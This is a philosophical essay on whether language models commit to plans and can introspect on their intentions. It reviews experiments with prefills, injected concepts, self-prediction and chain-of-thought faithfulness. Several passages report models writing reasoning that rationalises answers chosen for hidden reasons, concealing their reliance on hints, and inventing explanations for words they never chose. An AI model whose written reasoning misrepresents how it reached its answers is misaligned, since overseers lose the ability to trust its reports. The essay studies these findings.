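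One could reply to him that the commitment lies in the words the model has already written. Each word it produces becomes part of its input, and it cannot normally take the word back. Once the line reads "His hunger was like a starving", the word "habit" hardly fits, even if its feature is still active. The effect could be much greater in longer tasks. If a coding agent first writes that it will repair a program's search function before changing its layout, every later step can use that sentence. A different random draw might have led to a different plan, but this plan can now guide the whole task, just as the traveller's choice of train guides the rest of the trip after the toss.

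How we judge people may also support the reply. We hold the traveller to her trip without first identifying a single brain state as her commitment, since many states may contribute to it. An artificial agent's commitment might likewise belong to the whole system, including the model, its written plan and the program that feeds the plan back to the model.

I find this reply persuasive against the general claim that systems built on language models can't commit themselves. But a written plan does not commit an agent merely by existing, just as a shopping list left in a drawer doesn't settle what anyone will buy. Arghal and colleagues' model had its goal in writing at every step and still made a detour for a useless key.

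A model may sometimes choose its answer before it writes out its reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote out reasoning that led to those answers, as if the reasoning had produced them. If a model had already selected its answer internally, the written reasoning only justified that choice.

Elsewhere, Williams is more open to the idea that artificial systems can have intentions. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which he wrote with five others, distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art, and argues that all three may arise in at least some generative models, according to the abstract on his PhilPeople page. This is compatible with his doubts about rhyme words, since a state can be enough like an intention for one purpose but not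 for another.

An experiment could show whether a written plan commits an agent. Halfway through a task, the experimenter could offer a coding agent a method that conflicts with its plan, slightly better in some runs and much better in others. A committed agent should normally ignore the slightly better method and consider the much better one. The experimenter could then delete the plan from the model's input and repeat the test. If the agent now switched methods for any small gain, the written plan had been keeping it committed. If it carried on as before, its commitment would have to come from the work it had already done or from the model's activations.

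## Whether a language model can tell what it intended to say without reading it

If an experimenter deleted a coding agent's written plan, the agent could no longer read it, but might still be able to report the plan if some trace of it survived in the agent's activations. Most experiments have addressed the simpler question of whether a language model can tell if it meant to say a word in its last reply.

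### Reading, recomputing and recalling

People hear themselves speak but seldom need to listen to know what they are saying. A language model always receives its own output as input, but it can also use information from its earlier computation. At every token, the network stores some of the numbers it has computed, and its attention heads can use them at later tokens.

Suppose a user asks a model which word comes to mind when it reads "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." The model replies "bread", and the user asks whether it meant to say that. The model could read the sentence and its reply and judge that they don't go together. That would be observation, since anyone with a transcript could do the same.

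The model could also recompute what it would say about the painting and compare the result with "bread". This resembles how a woman can answer whether she intends to come to dinner by thinking about the dinner, and it has the same weakness. The result is what the model would say now, which may differ from what it was about to say before. To recall what it was about to say, the model would have to draw on activations from before the reply.

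A language model can't rely entirely on recalling its earlier activations instead of reading its output, because a random draw determines which of the possible tokens it produces. If "frame" and "nail" were equally likely, the earlier activations would contain no information about which one the model was going to produce.

How much this matters depends on how uncertain a model usually is. Researchers measure the uncertainty as entropy:

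H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and about 0.69 if two are equally likely. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that when a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote its own replies in a chat, its median entropy was 0.02. With only two possible tokens, that would mean one had a probability of about 99.7%. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74, roughly equivalent to choosing between six equally likely tokens. When a model like this one writes its own replies, the draw therefore usually adds little information about the next token beyond the probabilities already computed, though small uncertainties can add up over a long reply.

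### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models from Anthropic can report their own internal states. On Lindsey's definition, a model's description of such a state shows introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to do so is accurate, but its description is not grounded.
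3. Internality: the state doesn't influence the description by way of the model's output. A model that notices its own strange replies, and concludes that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules, fails this test.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as a state of its own, and the description comes from that representation. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love". It may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without having recognised anything about itself.

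A model fails the internality criterion if it learns what it intended to say by reading its output, and it fails the grounding criterion if it recomputes the intention afterward, at least if the state in question is the one the model was in before it replied. The fourth criterion requires a second-order representation, which Lindsey does not claim to have found directly. The experiments instead use questions that a model could not answer just by saying the word it was inclined to say.

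### Putting a word in a model's mouth

Lindsey gave each model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and inserted a random word as the model's reply. Text inserted this way is called a prefill, and it appears as the model's own output. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident, which was correct in the sense that they hadn't chosen the word.

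Lindsey then changed what the models could recall. To find a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for many other words. Lindsey added this vector to the model's activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes claimed that it had meant to say "bread".

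The model also invented reasons. In the example with "bread", it explained why the word had come to mind, recognised that the explanation was bizarre and took it back. In another example, the explanation was plausible enough for the model to assert it with confidence. Neither explanation could be true, because an experimenter had chosen the word. In the choice blindness experiments, people similarly explained choices they had not made.

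Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a prefilled word, and measured how often the model disowned the word under three conditions:

- with no vector
- with the vector for the prefilled word
- with the vector for some other random word

Opus 4.1 disowned the prefilled word less often when the vector matched it. Lindsey used the vector for another word to check that the effect didn't come from interference in general, and asked the model to copy out the sentence to check that the vector had not simply overwritten what the model read. Adding the vector only after the prefill, during the question about it, had no similar effect.

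The effect was strongest when Lindsey added the vector slightly over halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1, whereas two of Lindsey's other tests of introspection worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey infers that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect themselves. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many older or smaller Claude models showed weaker ones. Lindsey did not count an answer as disowning a word if the model first claimed the word and then backtracked, so these results slightly overstate how firmly the models accepted the words.

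Since the text was the same in all three conditions, reading cannot explain the difference. The control with the late vector shows that activations from before the reply mattered. But those activations also represented the sentence, so the vector may have made the sentence seem to be partly about bread. The model could then have worked out a likely reply from this distorted impression and found that "bread" fitted. The model copied the sentence correctly, which shows that it still had the words, but not that it understood them as before. Lindsey accepts that a model might use anything between the raw text and a late representation of its intended reply.

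### Other tests with prefills

G. and Lindsey tested for recall without constructing a vector. They gave the Llama model open prompts, such as a request to think of a food, and paired each with a specific prompt, such as a request to describe haggis. The model usually answered an open prompt with one of the same few topics, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before its first word. In some trials, they prefilled the reply to the open prompt with "Haggis is". The model had to finish the answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning.

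Once the reply was complete, the researchers replaced the numbers the network had stored for the open prompt with those for the haggis prompt, and left the text unchanged. They tried this with five topics on which the model had reliably noticed prefills, with a probability of reporting one between 56% and 99%. After the swap, that probability was below 1% for four topics and 16% for the fifth. The reverse swap could make the model wrongly report a prefill when it had freely chosen the topic, and did so for all eight topics they tried.

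They conclude that the model compares its reply with a stored intention, and does so only when it has to give a verdict. However, the stored numbers also represent what the user asked for. After the swap, it is as if the user had asked about haggis. A bystander who saw that request would find a reply about haggis natural and a reply about pizza suspicious, without knowing anything about the model's intentions. The verdict therefore depends on something the network stored before the reply, but that could be the request rather than an intention.

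G. and Lindsey also found a more automatic reaction to foreign text. Each of five models had lower entropy when continuing its own text than when continuing text by any of the others. Part of the explanation is an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was, given what the model had predicted. When the researchers strengthened this representation, entropy rose. A person's motor system makes a similar comparison between predicted and actual feedback. But the model's judgments about prefills did not depend on this reaction, since the swap had its full effect even when the researchers left out the part of the change that tracked surprise and entropy.

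In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise prefills without altering their activations, which neither experiment above shows. They wrote 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way however they were phrased. They then prefilled the model's reply with an argument for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on where the researchers placed them, and never disowned words it had written itself. With the most helpful instructions they tried, it recognised 95% of prefills placed in its reasoning.

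Much of this success may come from reading. The models were more likely to call a prefill foreign when its style didn't match their own, which anyone who knew their style could notice. In longer coding tasks, Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to formatting tags that the researchers' software had accidentally left in the text. Some other models were more likely to claim work as their own when it was successful, although success is weak evidence of who wrote something.

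### Noticing an injected concept

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model had to notice a change in its activations without any odd output to judge. Lindsey told it that a researcher would inject a "thought" into its network on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, it had to say yes before mentioning the injected concept, then name it correctly. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

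The vectors did not make the model more inclined to say yes to 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This is evidence against a general bias towards yes as the explanation for its reports of injected thoughts. In some trials the model failed to detect the injection. When Lindsey injected "ocean", it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected what the model said without the model detecting it, as an unnoticed motive can affect what a person says.

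Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen and Llama models. The models often detected an injection and raised no false alarms, but they frequently named the wrong concept, especially "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model detected concepts injected while it was storing the first turn of the conversation. The injection had ended by the time the model answered, so this is closer to recall.

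Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that these models may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the model's activations, pushed it towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues compare such a model with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. The program could be very accurate without representing its own states as its own. They could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those models may do better.

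*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence of a wider ability. In models trained to report simple internal signals, the components that detected anomalies also helped to report signals that arose naturally. But noticing an anomaly is not enough for knowing an intention. A woman who says the wrong name usually knows which name she meant, not just that something went wrong. The models in Lederman and Mahowald's study were weakest at identifying the content of what they detected.

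### Predicting one's own replies

A model might instead know what it is going to say by predicting it. Philosophers say people have privileged access to their mental states if they can know them in a way that nobody else can. Researchers test for something similar in models by checking whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same evidence can.

Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of how the first behaved. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, so it seems to have used information that the records did not contain. Singh and colleagues accept this but point out that the model may have simulated its own processing. Simulation would give the model privileged access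 to how it tends to behave, but it would involve recomputing rather than recalling an intention.

Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared models' statements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from its similarity to itself alone. Song and colleagues argue that this may also explain Binder's result, because models generally predict similar models better. Lindsey replies that a model still has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, but agrees that predicting its own behaviour this way is not introspection.

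Song and colleagues also asked models to estimate their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is drawn. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that had written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting was. Another model could infer the temperature equally well from the same text, so the reports clearly came from reading it.

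More recent results are also divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. For each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answers. This was true even of Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first. Larger models may have an advantage that small ones lack, but a model's explanations might also be more useful just because the model giving them is so similar to the one being explained, as Song and colleagues would suggest.

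Plunkett and colleagues found a kind of self-knowledge that is harder to explain in this way. Lindsey reports that they trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to the features of each option. A model might learn, for example, to give a flat's light three times as much weight as its size. The models could then state their weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their choices, and further training improved their answers. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge of how people choose flats.

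Singh and colleagues observe that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training rather than monitored their decisions as they made them. Plunkett's result shows that a model can learn what generally influences its decisions, but a report of an intention has to concern the particular case. A man may know that he is a cautious driver without knowing that he is now slowing down, and he may be wrong about why he slowed down on a given occasion.

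### Whether written reasoning expresses an intention

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes "I will convert the distances to miles and then add them", it seems to express an intention. It does if the sentence guides what the model does next, as a list guides a shopper. But the sentence might only predict steps the model would have taken anyway, or rationalise an answer the model had already selected, as the reasoning in Turpin's experiments did.

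Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how a model reached its answer. One test is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of models trained to reason. When these models relied on a hint, their reasoning acknowledged this less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The paper also cites a study in which rewarding models only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points.

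These figures are a good reason to distrust models' explanations of their answers, but they are weaker evidence about whether the reasoning expresses an intention. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still do everything it wrote that it would do, just as a shopper may follow his list while hiding why he wants the butter. To find out whether the reasoning guides the answer, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

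*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a chain of reasoning and checks whether they affect what follows. It finds that the causal role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes another experiment, in which researchers corrupted individual steps and found that steps lost their influence on the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. A chain may therefore begin as a plan and end as commentary on an answer that is already settled. The same article mentions evidence that a model's answer can be settled before the reasoning starts, so on other tasks the whole chain may be commentary.

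A model guided by a written plan has to read the plan. Reading it doesn't make the model's knowledge of what it is doing observational in Anscombe's sense, as long as the model uses the text to act, as Falvey's mathematician uses her proof, and not as evidence of what it has done.

### What practical knowledge would require

Even perfect recall would not amount to practical knowledge. Lindsey's grounding criterion requires a model's description to depend on the state it describes, as speculative knowledge does. If a model consults stored activations to find out what it was about to say, it is doing something like looking at a record, though one inside the network. Anscombe would presumably have called this inner observation and denied that people know their intentional actions by it.

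This does not show that models lack practical knowledge. "Did you mean to say that?" is a question about the past, and a person may also need memory to answer it. Practical knowledge is an agent's knowledge of what it is doing, and it helps to bring the action about. To look for it in a model, researchers would have to study descriptions that the model forms before or during an action and test whether they affect the action.

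Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, come closest to such a study. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they estimated how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of producing that word now or later, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts. This gave them a set of representations that a model is ready to put into words. They found signs that some of these representations concern the model's own conduct. For instance, when they prefilled a reply that went against the model's preferences, a representation of "but" appeared.

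They then trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. When they removed the representations that the training had added, such as those of "honest" and "integrity", most of the improvement disappeared. The model's disposition to say certain things about its conduct seems to have changed that conduct, and practical knowledge requires influence in this direction. But a model can represent honesty without representing what it is doing, just as a person may act better because she has principles in mind but cannot learn from them whether she is writing a letter or a poem.

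Sometimes what a model can report has no influence on what it does. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's representation of Spanish with one of French while it was reading a Spanish passage. The model said that the passage was in French, but when it had to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish. Its reportable representation of the language did not guide its choice of words. If someone asked such a model which language it was writing in, it might only guess, as a bystander would, and guess wrong.

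Dehaene and Naccache also describe a case in which a representation did guide the output. The model was given a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and had to name a country other than the one the passage implied. Removing the representation of "France" from some of the earlier layers made the model say "France" about five times as often. The model seems to have used its representation of the word to avoid saying it. This is control of an action by a representation of that action, though the model did not have to report what it was doing.

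The prefill results show that a model can recognise a mistake without correcting it, or correct it without recognising it. Wang and colleagues recorded whether Opus 4.5 recognised the prefill and whether it returned to its usual preference. When they prefilled the beginning of a direct answer, it recognised the prefill but went along with it in 28% of trials. When they prefilled its reasoning, it returned to its own preference without recognising the prefill in 25% of trials. The first case resembles the detective's knowledge, while the second is more like the shopper's because the model changed what it was doing. But the preference itself may have caused that change without the model having any description of what it was doing.

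A better test would examine how a model responds when its action doesn't match what it said it was doing. Suppose a user lets a coding agent choose a new name for a function, and the agent says it is changing the name to "total" throughout the program. The experimenter makes the change fail in one file and lets the agent discover this. If the agent only reports that it changed the name in most of the files, it is treating its original statement as a record of what happened. If it goes back and changes the name in the remaining file, it is treating the mistake as one in performance, as Anscombe said of the man who says he is pressing one button but presses another.

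The agent might do this because the user wanted the name changed everywhere, so the experimenter must also test whether the agent's own description influences its edits. Partway through, she could change the name in the description to "sum", either in the text or in the activations. If the description guides the action, the agent should use "sum" in later edits and go back to correct the earlier ones. As a control, she could present the same sentence as another program's forecast of what the agent will do. An agent that distinguished an intention from a prediction would then treat the mismatch as a mistake in the forecast and leave its edits unchanged.

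Passing this test would show that a self-description can guide an agent's conduct, but the description must also be true to count as knowledge. If the editing software reported success without changing anything, the agent would, like the painter with the wrong paint, confidently describe something that wasn't happening. It could know what it was doing only if its tools were reliable or it checked the files as it worked. Checking would mean relying on observation, as the man at the pump does when he watches his device.
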